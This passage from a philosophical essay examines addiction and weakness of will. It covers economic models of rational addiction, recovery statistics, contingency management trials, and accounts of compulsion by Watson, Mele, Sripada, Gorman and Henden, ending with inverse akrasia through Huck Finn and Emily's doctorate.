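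Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at the months after a state enacted a tax increase but before it took effect. Sales figures for these months are misleading because people stock up. In California, sales jumped from 6.68 packs a head in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before the tax rose from 10 to 35 cents. Gruber and Köszegi therefore used US birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. They found that mothers smoked less once a state had enacted an increase, even though cigarettes did not yet cost more. An expected price rise of 10 per cent reduced smoking by about 1.8 per cent.

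In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) reproduced this result with 150 tax changes, but found that states raising cigarette taxes were also spending more on discouraging smoking and banning it in more places, while their newspapers ran more headlines about it. When Rees-Jones and Rozema controlled for these changes and for political donations by tobacco companies, the early response shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They stress that this does not rule out some response to future prices.

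Even a clear early response to future prices would not show that smokers carry out consistent plans. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and found that it predicted nearly the same response, so their data could not distinguish the two models. They think other evidence favours present bias. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue.

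*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on social media use. Temporary payments for using social media less reduced use even after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. But people seemed to give little weight to habit formation when deciding how much to use it, and they used it substantially less when they could set limits on their own future screen time. Social media may differ from nicotine in many ways, but these results count against the assumption that people foresee how their habits will develop and plan accordingly.

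### Heyman on single choices and whole patterns

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, agrees that people with addictions choose to use drugs but denies that the choice is rational. Drugs bring immediate benefits and later harms. A drug can therefore be the best option when someone compares only what is available at the moment (a *local* frame of reference, in Heyman's terms) but the worst when they also consider future harms and other people's needs (a *global* frame).

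Suppose that a woman would value a drug-free day at 10 and a day with the drug at 13 if she had not used the drug for a month. Each day of use in the past thirty days lowers the value of both kinds of day by 0.3, because she loses money, sleep and her family's trust when she uses.

| Days of use in the past 30 | A drug-free day | A day with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
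| 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 1 | 4 |

Whatever she has done so far, using the drug today is worth 3 more to her than not using it. If she decides this way every day, she ends up with days worth 4 when she could have had days worth 10. Stopping then looks worse than ever, because her first drug-free day will be worth only 1. Psychologists call this tendency to shift towards whichever option is currently better *melioration*. Heyman and a colleague gave people a choice task in which melioration lowered their total earnings, and current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to meliorate.

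Becker and Murphy's addict would weigh the effect on later days when deciding whether to use. Ainslie's smoker also thinks about later days, but his preference changes as the cigarette gets close. The woman in the example need never change her preference, because she compares only one day of using with one day of not using and gets the same answer each time.

Heyman's account fits someone who has stopped thinking about how her life is going as a whole. It fits less well with someone who says, while taking the drug, that the whole pattern is a disaster. She has made the global comparison but still chosen by the local one. Heyman says that which frame prevails depends on a person's concern for things like her family, future and reputation, but this drug user may care about all of them as she uses. Explaining her case requires something like Mele's account of how desire can depart from judgment.

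### Pickard on what drugs do for people

Pickard worked part time for ten years in a British clinic for people with personality disorders, many of whom also had addictions. In an interview for Philosophy Talk's *What Is Addiction?* (2026), she defined addiction as a pattern of drug use that persists despite evident and severe harm and goes profoundly against the person's own good. This definition leaves open why the pattern persists. She objects to defining addiction as a brain disease because that would assume an answer to a question that research ought to settle.

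Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, argues that no single explanation of addiction fits everyone. Some people take drugs to cope with poverty, mental illness or the effects of a terrible childhood. Others want to escape themselves because they feel empty or bad inside. Some want to harm themselves or to die, and the damage may be part of why they use. Some are in denial about what the drug is doing to them. Pickard's view is broader than the claim that addiction is simply a choice, because she also accepts that some people struggle with cravings and self-control, and that brain pathology may matter in some cases.

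Pickard gives particular attention to identity. Someone who has lived as an addict for many years may depend on drug use for her friends, daily routine and sense of who she is, and may be unable to imagine herself without it. Pickard draws on an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Half said they were ex-smokers. Six months later, half of that group were still abstinent, while everyone who had answered "smoker" was smoking again.

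Pickard infers that calling themselves ex-smokers helps people quit, and suggests that calling themselves addicts might likewise keep people using. Larger studies also link non-smoking identities to abstinence. But people who already felt confident or had weaker cravings may have been more willing to call themselves ex-smokers, so the label may have predicted success without causing it.

Pickard first doubted that addiction was a disease when she saw how patients in her clinic stopped using drugs. As she explained in Overthink's *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, a patient would sign a contract promising to quit and to call other members of the group if he was struggling. The others wrote messages of support on the contract, and he carried it all week. The contracts helped many patients, though not all. Pickard concludes that their drug use cannot have been due simply to a brain disease that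 compelled it, because a piece of paper could not cure such a disease.

Her argument is effective against the claim that these patients were helpless, but less so against the milder view that their control was impaired. A contract and a telephone call may be what a person needs if he finds it hard to resist alone, whereas someone who used drugs only because he thought it worthwhile would have no use for them.

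### Who recovers?

If addiction permanently took away choice, few people would recover without treatment. In the early 1970s Lee Robins studied US soldiers returning from Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and easy to find. About a fifth of the enlisted men had been addicted there. Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 veterans and found that about 5 per cent of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again in their first year home. Within three years, 12 per cent had become addicted again, although about half had used narcotics again.

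Becker and Murphy, citing later work by Robins, add that many veterans stayed addicted and that others became dependent on alcohol instead. On their theory, most of the men must have come home before reaching the tipping point. The results are also consistent with a theory based on cues, because the men had left behind the places and people they associated with heroin.

Surveys of the general population also show high rates of recovery. Heyman uses interviews with more than 42,000 American adults. Half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at clinically significant levels within 4 years of becoming dependent. For marijuana this took 6 years, and for alcohol 16. Roughly the same share of those still dependent recovered each year, however long they had been dependent. That share works out at about 16 per cent for cocaine and 4 per cent for alcohol. *Addiction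 and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* describes an earlier survey of 19,000 people, in which about three quarters of those who had become dependent on drugs by the age of 24 reported no drug symptoms by 37.

A disease that cleared up at random would also produce a steady rate of recovery, so the rate alone does not show that people decide to recover. Heyman's argument therefore depends more on who quits and why. People who quit often mention money, fear of prison, or wanting their children's respect, all of which influence other major decisions too. Only 16 per cent of those currently dependent were in treatment, including self-help groups. Heyman thinks addiction came to look chronic because researchers used to study mainly patients in prison hospitals and similar institutions, many of whom had no job or family to go back to.

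*How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* supports Heilig and colleagues' suspicion that many of these people were never severely addicted. In one large US survey, 60 per cent of people who had ever met the standard criteria for an alcohol disorder had not met them in the past year. Under stricter criteria, the figure was 37 per cent. Heilig and colleagues also point out that nearly 10 per cent of people with alcohol dependence in the survey Heyman uses, or more than 1 per cent of the US population, never recovered during the study. The analysis also left out opioids.

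Heyman considered whether the surveys missed people who had died or would not cooperate, and thinks there were too few of them to change the overall picture. He also doubts that people merely switched drugs, because dependence on any illicit drug falls sharply with age. Neither answer deals with severity. At most, the surveys show that recovery is common among people who meet the usual criteria, and less common among those with serious alcohol problems or opioid addiction.

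But neither side can settle the dispute about control by counting recoveries. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* distinguishes whether a person lacks control during an episode from whether the episode ends. A woman may be unable to control her drinking for four years and then regain control, while a man who drinks until he dies may have been able to stop throughout.

### Drugs against company, sweets and money

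The title of Pickard's book refers to experiments in which a rat alone in a cage, with nothing else to do, presses a lever for cocaine until it dies. In experiments that Heyman cites, rats that could choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin preferred the saccharin, even after taking a lot of cocaine. In one experiment, the chance that a rat would switch from cocaine to saccharin was about 85 per cent, however much cocaine it had taken before.

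In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that had learned to take methamphetamine or heroin choose between the drug and time with another rat. The rats, including those that scored high on measures of addiction, overwhelmingly chose company. Delaying the company, or punishing the rats for choosing it, made them more likely to take the drug.

In laboratory studies, people also give up drugs for other rewards. The neuroscientist Carl Hart recruited regular crack users who were not looking for treatment and had them live in a hospital ward. They sampled a dose of cocaine in the morning, then chose several times during the day between the same dose and five dollars in cash or vouchers. They usually took the cocaine when the dose was large, but often took the money when the dose was small.

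*Contingency management* applies the same idea to treatment by paying people for negative drug tests. In 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial with 40 people dependent on cocaine. All received counselling, and half also earned vouchers for each negative urine test. The vouchers grew in value with every consecutive negative test and fell to the starting amount after a positive one. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group.

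The gains often fade when the payments end. In 2014, Lois Benishek and colleagues pooled trials that used prizes as rewards and found no remaining advantage six months after treatment. A later analysis by Meredith Ginley and colleagues, which covered more kinds of payment and follow-up of up to a year, found that the odds of abstinence were still about a fifth higher for people who had been paid.

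Critics take the fading of the benefits after payments end as a sign that payments leave the underlying disorder untouched. But Heyman would also expect the benefits to fade. If people choose drugs because the alternatives are poor, they will go back to drugs when the alternatives become poor again, just as Venniro's rats took more of the drug when social contact was delayed. The fading therefore counts against contingency management as a lasting cure, but it doesn't show which theory of addiction is right.

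As Heilig and colleagues understand compulsion, a person can use compulsively and still respond to other rewards. Ray Briggs, a presenter of Philosophy Talk, imagines an alcoholic in a bar who sees someone pour poison into his drink. The man will surely leave it alone, so he isn't an automaton. Briggs's co-presenter, Josh Landy, replies that the man will order another. Refusing a drink that would kill him tonight doesn't show that he can resist one that will harm him slowly.

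Vouchers raise a similar difficulty. When a cocaine user abstains for ten dollars, Heyman can say that the money gave him a better reason to use abilities he already had, while Heilig and colleagues can say that he needed the extra reason because his control was weak. The experiments do refute the view that people with addictions cannot respond to reasons at all, but few scientists on either side now hold it.

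### What drug use shows about values

If Becker and Murphy are right, a smoker who lights a cigarette prefers it to everything he could have had instead, including better health later. He may wish cigarettes were harmless or that he had never started, but given his past, he is getting what he wants. On their view, governments should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smoking does to other people. The smoker in Gruber and Köszegi's model also harms himself in ways he would have ruled out beforehand, and they estimate that the best tax for him is at least a dollar a pack higher. Since the two kinds of smoker react to prices in almost the same way, a government cannot tell from cigarette sales which kind it is taxing.

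On Heyman's account, taking a drug shows only that someone prefers a day with the drug to a day without it. She may never have compared a life with the drug to a life without it, so even thousands of these choices might be no evidence of which life she would prefer. If she does make that comparison and quits, her decision is better evidence of which life she prefers. However, someone who keeps using may have made the same comparison and failed to act on it.

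On Pickard's account, we need to know why a particular person uses before we can tell what his use shows about his values. A man who spends every evening drinking with his only friends may value their company more than his health, and his drinking is then fairly good evidence that he does. Another man may drink just as much because he doesn't believe that alcohol is damaging his liver. His drinking shows what he would want if that belief were true, and a scan might change his mind. A woman who drinks because she hates herself might keep drinking even after seeing a similar scan of her own liver.

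## Whether weakness can be told apart from compulsion

A man's drinking is better evidence of what he values if he could have stayed sober. Most people also think that a weak-willed person, unlike a compelled one, could have resisted. Gary Watson rejected this view in *Skepticism about Weakness of the Will* (1977). Unlike Socrates and Hare, he accepted that people knowingly act against their better judgment, but he argued that when they do, they are no more able to resist than people acting under compulsion.

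### Watson's argument

Mele's (2005) encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will* sets out Watson's argument and replies to it. Suppose the smoker on the balcony judges that it would be best not to smoke, but smokes anyway. Watson's argument runs as follows.

1. If he chose not to resist, he changed his mind about what was best, so he did not act against his better judgment.
2. If he made too little effort because he thought resisting was not worth the trouble, he also changed his mind, since judging it best not to smoke includes judging that the effort is worthwhile.
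3. If he made too little effort because he misjudged how much he would need, his fault was misjudgment, which is different from weakness of will.
4. The only remaining explanation is that he was unable to resist.

Watson still thought we could distinguish weakness from compulsion, but only by comparing the person with other people. A weak-willed person gives in to a desire that he could have resisted if he had developed normal self-control, while a compelled person's desire would have overcome even normal self-control. *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'* describes this distinction as normative, because it depends on which desires people ought to be able to resist. On Watson's view, the smoker is weak if most people would have put the cigarette away, and the unwilling addict is compelled if his craving would have overcome almost anyone.

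We judge physical strength by similar comparisons, calling a man weak if he cannot lift a suitcase but not if he cannot lift a car. Still, Watson's view has an odd consequence. Suppose two men with equally strong cravings and equal self-control both give in. One lives in a monastery where everyone has trained for years to resist such cravings, and the other lives among people who would all have given in too. By the standards of their communities, the first man is weak and the second is compelled, even though there is no difference in what goes on in their minds. Watson's view also means that we blame the weak-willed person for failing to develop self-control earlier, which seems unfair to someone who never had much chance to.

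### Was the weak person able to resist?

Mele doubts that choosing not to resist always involves a change of mind. He imagines a boy, Alex, who plans with his friend Bob to become blood brothers by cutting their palms and shaking hands. Alex judges it best to make the cut at once, and decides to do it. When the knife is very close to his skin, he stops on purpose because he is averse to cutting himself. He has chosen not to go on, but he still thinks he should have made the cut, and he is upset with himself for chickening out. Later he tries again without looking, and succeeds.

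As Mele points out, Watson cannot reply that judging an act best is enough for intending to do it, since he believes that compelled people intentionally do what they judge they should not. If the story makes sense, Watson has not ruled out a choice not to resist, though the example does not prove that Alex was free to cut himself the first time.

Mele also thinks that few desires are irresistible, because people can usually weaken them with techniques of self-control. But someone who most wants to give in seems to have no motive to use those techniques. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, presents this as a dilemma. If Sally's strongest desire is to eat a slice of key lime pie, she will eat it without trying to stop herself. If her strongest desire is to stay on her diet, she doesn't need willpower.

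Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith answered that self-control at such moments is not something a person does. A thought simply comes to her, perhaps of fat curdling in her stomach, and the desire weakens. If this were the only kind of self-control, a weak-willed person might just be someone who didn't have the helpful thought, and it would be hard to say he could have resisted. Sripada objects that resisting temptation feels like doing something, and that people tell themselves to do it. He proposes that deliberation and emotion motivate people through separate systems, and that the deliberative system can block a stronger desire from the emotional one. If so, the smoker could have refused the cigarette even when he wanted it most. Accepting this means giving up Davidson's principle that people do what they most want.

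Watson would then ask why the smoker did not refuse. Perhaps the smoker was able to refuse and simply failed to. Mele describes a professional baseball pitcher who aims at the strike zone and misses, although he was able to hit it. Mele uses the example against a different argument, but it also casts doubt on Watson's fourth premise. The pitcher did not choose to miss and need not have been lazy, but it doesn't follow that he was unable to hit the strike zone.

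Smith bases his own distinction on unexercised capacities. According to Cohen and Handfield, he thinks people have one capacity to judge correctly what to do and another to form desires that match their judgments. A weak-willed person has the second capacity but does not exercise it, and a compelled person lacks it. A single act cannot show whether someone has this capacity because, as Henden explains in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will*, on Smith's view a capacity shows itself across a range of similar situations. We should therefore ask whether the smoker would have refused if he had been a little less tired, if the packet had been in the kitchen, or if he had coughed on his way out.

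Frankfurt's unwilling addict would, by stipulation, give in every time. Real people are harder to classify. A smoker might refuse in most of these situations and a heroin user in a few. Smith's account does not specify how many refusals would show that someone is weak rather than compelled, or how similar a situation must be to the actual one to count.

### The police officer at the elbow

The economist Bryan Caplan proposes a simpler test. If changing someone's incentives is enough to change what he does, he was able to act differently all along and preferred not to. By this test, most people with addictions would count as able to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* reports that they avoid drugs when a police officer is "at the elbow", and that modest payments can get them to abstain, as in the voucher trials. Many go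 without drugs for days or weeks when they try to quit. People asked by researchers to rate their desires for drugs usually give moderate ratings and almost never the highest.

These findings are strong evidence that cravings are not usually irresistible. But someone who refrains in front of a police officer may still lack the capacity that Smith describes. Cohen and Handfield imagine a person who has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places. On the day of a competition, a nervous benefactor takes control of his vocal cords and makes him produce the right digits, so he succeeds without using his own ability. Likewise, an addict who leaves a drug alone because he fears arrest has shown that he can respond to that fear, but not that he can leave the drug alone because he judges it best to.

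Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, objects that Caplan's test examines a person's control at one moment, whereas people with mental disorders have to keep control for months or years. A man who washes his hands a hundred times a day could stop at once if someone held a gun to his head, but that tells us little about whether he could resist the same urge all year without the gun.

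### Unreliable control

Sripada argues that urges, habits and wandering thoughts lead to action unless the person blocks them, and that nobody blocks them perfectly. Psychologists study this kind of control with the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and must name the ink colour while holding back their habit of reading the word. They can do this on any given trial, but over hundreds of trials most people make some mistakes.

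Sripada thinks attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder works in a similar way. People with the disorder ignore most distractions, but they face so many that even a slightly raised failure rate leads to forgotten appointments and unfinished work. He has also applied this idea to relapse in addiction.

Even a smoker with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge will probably give in eventually, and sooner if the urges come more often. With 20 urges a day, or 140 a week, his chance of getting through a week without smoking is 0.99^140, or about 24 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes if he has fewer urges or is more likely to resist each one.

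| Chance of resisting each urge | Urges a day | Chance of a week without smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 24% |
| 99% | 5 | 70% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 87% |
| 99.99% | 20 | 99% |

None of these urges is irresistible, and the smoker would probably refuse every cigarette if a police officer were watching. Yet he will most likely smoke within the week. The figures are invented, but they suggest why vouchers and avoiding other smokers can both help so much. If a voucher reduced his failures from one urge in a hundred to one in a thousand, he would probably get through the week without smoking.

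This account also avoids a problem for the view that cravings are merely hard to resist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, getting to work early or changing a baby's messy nappy is hard, but that kind of difficulty does not excuse people who fail to do it. The Stroop task shows that someone can be unreliable even at things that take little effort.

It is less clear whether unreliable control excuses any particular cigarette. The smoker had a 99 per cent chance of resisting the urge he gave in to, so giving in looks like ordinary weakness. But it would be unreasonable to expect him to resist all 140 urges. Perhaps we can hold him responsible for each lapse without taking his eventual lapse as a sign that he did not care about quitting.

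In a later version of his view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sripada suggests that people with addictions do not reliably notice and correct distorted impressions. For example, a man may have the impression that he cannot cope without a drink, and only sometimes recognise that it is false. *Weakness and compulsion* (2011) goes further and argues that compulsion is a cognitive deficiency, in which people have a distorted view of what they can do. It also claims that a compelled person, unlike a weak-willed one, does not desire to do what he does. This is hard to apply to the unwilling addict, who plainly desires the drug.

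Sripada argues that his account, unlike the choice view, can explain why many people work hard at treatment month after month. Their effort would be puzzling if they preferred to behave as they do. This is a good objection to Becker and Murphy, who assume that addicts have stable preferences. It has less force against Ainslie, because a drinker whose preferences reverse could sincerely prefer sobriety at the clinic in the morning and a drink in the evening.

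### Does resisting wear people down?

The calculation assumes that resisting one urge does not affect the next. Kevin Zaragoza disagrees. In his account, a compelled person resists the same urge again and again, and the strain makes resisting harder and harder until he cannot bear it and gives in. Zaragoza objects that Watson compares people only with their neighbours and so leaves out how compulsion feels. The unwilling addict struggles desperately, so he fits Zaragoza's description of compulsion. A smoker who steps out on the balcony without a struggle counts as weak on this account, even if he wants the cigarette very much.

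Sripada gives a similar explanation of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A person can resist any one urge to wash his hands, but he may have dozens or hundreds a day. Resisting is unpleasant and uses mental capacities he needs for planning and solving problems, and over time the burden becomes too great.

Some psychologists proposed a mechanism for this, called *ego depletion*. They held that all self-control draws on the same limited resource, so people who use it on one task have less left for the next. Holton similarly compared willpower to a muscle. Neil Levy, in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'*, used the theory to argue that weakness of will is the depletion of the resources needed for slow, deliberate thinking. On his view, a smoker might give in after a day of difficult meetings because he is too depleted to correct his first impressions, even though his craving is no stronger than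 usual.

Large replications have found little or no sign of ego depletion. In the usual experiment, some people do a task that requires self-control and others do an easier one, and then everyone does a demanding task. Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated such an experiment in 23 laboratories and reported in 2016 that the average effect was close to zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported in 2021 that a project in 36 laboratories had found at most a very small effect.

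These results seriously weaken Levy's explanation. They are less damaging to Zaragoza and Sripada, because resisting can be stressful and distracting even if it uses up no general resource. The experiments also tested people over a single session, whereas someone trying to stay off heroin may have to resist for months. But people who think months of resisting wear down self-control need evidence from studies that last that long.

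### Acting to get rid of a desire

Gorman (2023) distinguishes weakness from compulsion without asking whether the person could have resisted. In both, a person most wants to act on one desire but acts on another. She is compelled if she acts on the second desire through its sheer force, or just to get rid of it. She is weak-willed if she would have given some weight to acting on it for the sake of something else, had she thought about it at that moment, and this helps explain why she acted.

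On Gorman's account, a smoker who wants ten quiet minutes on the balcony is weak-willed, even if he would have found it extremely hard to stay indoors. If he smokes only to stop the craving, he is compelled, even if he could easily have resisted. Gorman accepts that this will sometimes seem too harsh, as when a drinker counts as weak-willed because he wants to relax a little, though he drinks almost entirely to silence an urge. Gorman suggests that we may learn less about him from such an act than if he had drunk only to relax.

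The opposite worry is that people who could easily have resisted will escape blame. Gorman replies that they may still be responsible for how they manage a compulsive urge. For example, two people might shout the same slur in public. One does so out of hostility towards a minority. The other has no such hostility but has Tourette syndrome, which in rare cases causes urges to utter slurs. She could have held the slur back until nobody was in earshot, but chose not to because waiting was uncomfortable. Gorman thinks we can blame her for not waiting, but not for the attitude that the slur normally expresses.

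This distinction is harder to apply to withdrawal. In an article listed on PhilArchive, Arthur Krieger argues that the emotional pain of withdrawal compels much addictive behaviour. Someone who takes heroin to stop that pain wants relief from feeling dreadful as well as from the desire for heroin, and this further aim might make him weak-willed in Gorman's sense. Yet many people would consider withdrawal one of the clearest cases of compulsion.

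### Is addiction a kind of akrasia?

Heather, in *The concept of akrasia as the foundation for a dual systems theory*, regards addiction as an extreme form of akrasia. People with addictions know that their behavior is bad for them and have resolved to stop, as many other people do with less dangerous temptations. Science Trends' *Is Addictive Behavior Compulsive?* similarly argues that using a drug despite knowing the harm is irrational but not therefore compulsive. Heather and Segal (2013), in *Understanding addiction*, use Davidson's work to explain how someone can feel compelled to do what he is obviously doing intentionally. Their approach seems promising, since Davidson thought that people who act against their better judgment cannot fully understand why they do it.

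Henden agrees that people with addictions often act against a judgment they still hold. Some relapse out of habit, with little awareness of what they are doing. Others try to resist even while looking for the drug. Henden quotes the psychologist Robert West, who says that people whose restraint fails often have no sense of having changed their minds. They feel they have failed to control themselves and let themselves down.

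But Henden does not think this is ordinary weakness of will, for which we criticise people because they have not tried hard enough. He counts an effort as sufficient if it would have been enough for an equally motivated person with normal self-control. Many people with addictions try that hard and still fail repeatedly. He asks us to compare two people who take cocaine against their better judgment, only one of whom is addicted. Both could have resisted, but he says we are less inclined to criticise the addicted person because we assume resisting would have been harder for her.

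Like Watson, Henden relies on a comparison with normal people, but he also suggests why addicted people find it harder to resist. In a version of the Stroop task, people with addictions are slower to name the ink colour of drug-related words than of other words, while people without addictions are not. This suggests that anything connected with the drug captures an addicted person's attention before she can decide what to attend to. Some psychologists think the delay might instead come from craving or from an effort not to think about the words. Henden replies that studies of eye movements also support the explanation based on attention.

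Heather could accept all of this and say that it explains why the akrasia is extreme. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, similarly hold that drugs produce stronger desires by an unusual route, but that resisting these desires is the same kind of challenge as resisting ordinary temptation. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the word "weakness". Henden uses it to mean a failure to make enough effort, so an addicted person who tries hard and relapses can be akratic without being weak-willed in that sense.

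Henden and Heather also disagree about more than words. Henden thinks people who are content with their addiction may still lack control, because the drug always takes priority in their reasoning, or would if it became scarce or started to damage their health. These people do not judge that they should stop, so they cannot be akratic when they use. Heather's account does not seem to cover them, unless he denies that they are addicted.

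### Observations that would help

Researchers would learn more from records of many urges than from one cigarette. They could ask people who have just quit smoking to note each urge and whether they gave in. If control is unreliable in the way the calculation assumes, the chance of giving in should not depend on how many urges someone has recently resisted, whereas it should rise with each resisted urge if resisting wears people down. Researchers would also have to ask how strong each urge was, because a bad day at work might make urges stronger and more frequent.

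Researchers could test Gorman's distinction by offering smokers a medicine that stops cravings for an hour but is not enjoyable. Someone who smokes only to get rid of the craving should then not smoke during that hour. A man who smokes to get ten minutes to himself may still go out on the balcony for a cigarette. If compulsion depends on people's false beliefs about what they can do, as *Weakness and compulsion* suggests, convincing them that they can resist should help even if their cravings stay the same.

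Researchers could test Dill and Holton's view against Henden's by comparing people with and without addictions who have equally strong desires and try equally hard to resist them. If those with addictions still give in more often, something other than the strength of the desire must be making it harder for them to resist. Henden's explanation would predict that they have more trouble looking away from the drug.

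Such a study could show how many people would have resisted a particular craving. But we would still have to decide how much self-control to expect from someone who has smoked for twenty years, so the study could not show whether Watson draws the line between weakness and compulsion in the right place.

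## Whether the judgment or the act speaks for the person

Even if researchers could show that someone was able to do what he judged best, we would still have to decide whether his judgment or his act better represents what he values. In most of the examples so far, the judgment was sensible and the act was a lapse. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, drew attention to the opposite case, which they called inverse akrasia. Their main example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

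### Huck and Jim

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) introduced the example to philosophers. Huck, a boy from rural Missouri, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck begins to think that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. Jim then says that he will save up to buy his children out of slavery, and will arrange to steal them if he cannot. Horrified, Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels relieved.

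As Huck sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck feels sick but tells himself he has to go through with it. Two men hunting runaway slaves then ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth but cannot get the words out. He says the man is white, and thinks he has been a coward.

Bennett noticed that all of Huck's reasons favor reporting Jim. Huck can explain why he should do it, since he has never questioned the principle that people can own slaves. Only his feelings for Jim oppose it. Bennett called these feelings *sympathy* and distinguished them from any judgment about what one ought to do.

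Bennett did not think people should simply follow their feelings. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor might be wrong to give in to her sympathy and keep the doctor away. He also thought Huck drew the wrong lesson from realising that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Huck gives up trying to do right and decides to do whatever comes handiest. Bennett replied that principles protect people from acting badly when they are angry or depressed and their sympathies fail them. Huck could have kept some principles and revised them in the light of what he felt for Jim. But Bennett refused to give his own sympathies "a blank cheque". He thought it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, despite ghastly incidents that might have turned a sympathetic person into a pacifist.

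### Emily's doctorate

Arpaly's other example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is not about morality. Emily has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. From time to time she reconsiders, discounts her growing restlessness and sadness, and concludes that she should persevere. But her talents do not suit a career in chemistry, and she is very different from the people who thrive in the programme. One day she quits on impulse, though she still judges that she should stay.

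Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that a person who overlooks a reason, or gives it too little weight, may have most reason to do what she judges she should not. As Tappolet summarises the point, someone can be more sensitive to her reasons than she can recognise intellectually. Emily's restlessness may be a sensitivity of this kind. Robert Audi argued in the same year that acting against one's judgment always counts somewhat against the rationality of the act. But he thought the act could still be rational on balance if the judgment does not fit the person's beliefs and wants, and those beliefs and wants lead her to act.

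In a paper published in 2000, Arpaly denied that a person's best judgment has any special authority. She argued that it is one belief among many, and that Emily's decision to quit fits better with the rest of what Emily believes and wants. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a later statement of this view, in which Arpaly allows that akrasia may be trivially irrational, but says that in some cases following one's best judgment would be significantly irrational.

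Arpaly's claim is about how an observer should assess Emily, or how Emily might assess herself when she looks back. It does not imply that Emily should have told herself to ignore her judgment. Another blog post, *acting rationally* (2019), quotes Arpaly as refusing to give such advice and points out that nobody could follow it. If Emily decided that quitting was more reasonable, she would have changed her best judgment, and by quitting she would be acting on it.

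### Is it still bad reasoning?

Defenders of the traditional view can accept that Emily had most reason to quit. They object that she concluded her reasons favoured staying and then didn't act on that conclusion, which they consider a fault in reasoning however well things turn out. Similarly, a bookkeeper who adds up a column, gets 412 and writes down 421 should not have written 421, even if she made a mistake in the addition and 421 happens to be the right total.

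According to Davidson's principle of continence, rationality requires acting on such a conclusion. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) traces the fault to irrational self-mistrust, because rational action depends on being able to trust one's own judgment. On this view, if Emily has good grounds for doubting her judgment about chemistry, she should reopen the question rather than leave while still judging that she ought to stay.

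Arpaly could reply that it matters why the bookkeeper wrote 421. Suppose she left a receipt for 9 out of her addition, and a half-conscious memory of it affected what she wrote. Her method is still faulty, but what she wrote reflects something she knows that her addition missed. Emily's feelings might similarly reflect facts about her life that she dismisses when she deliberates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones and Christine Tappolet have stressed the role of emotions in rational akrasia, partly on the grounds that emotions arise fairly independently of conscious judgment.

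Both sides could therefore agree that Emily's act was well supported and that she reasoned badly, but still disagree about whether support or good reasoning makes an act rational. We can learn little about what she values from the fault in her reasoning, though. The fault lies in the step from her judgment to her act, and her judgment may have been a poor account of what matters to her.

### Praise, blame and the whole self

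Many theories of praise and blame identify a person with his reflective judgment or his second-order volitions. Huck is in the same position as the unwilling addict by Frankfurt's test. Huck has two conflicting desires, wants the desire to report Jim to win, tries to act on it, and fails. If the addict can say that his craving is not really his own, Huck should be able to say the same about his loyalty to Jim, and he would then deserve no credit for saving Jim. Yet most readers think that saving Jim shows Huck to be a good boy.

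Arpaly and Schroeder propose a *whole self* view, on which a person deserves more praise or blame for an act the better the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into his personality. A belief or desire is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with his other deep beliefs and desires. On this view, Huck deserves praise if his affection for Jim is deep and fits with the rest of his character. Likewise, an addict deserves less blame if his craving, however strong, conflicts with most of what he cares about. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes related theories, on which a person's conduct can show what he truly cares about even if he does not endorse caring about it or know that he does.

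The whole-self theory has some difficulty with Huck, however. His belief that Jim belongs to Miss Watson also seems deep, since he grew up with it and is miserable when he acts against it. The belief conflicts with his affection for Jim, so neither is perfectly integrated. Arpaly and Schroeder need to show that the affection is deeper or has more support from the rest of his character, and it is not obvious how to measure either.

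### Squeamish, lucky, or responding to Jim?

A sceptic could say that Huck was merely squeamish, like someone who cannot bear to watch a vet give their dog an injection it needs. If so, it was only luck that his squeamishness led him to do something good, and his lie would not show that he valued Jim's freedom. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) takes Bennett to be committed to the view that when sympathy defeats morality, irrationality triumphs over reason. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, also thinks that if Huck acted on a mere feeling, it is hard to see why we should think well of him. He points out that people can do the right thing akratically out of fear, inattention or a habit of conforming.

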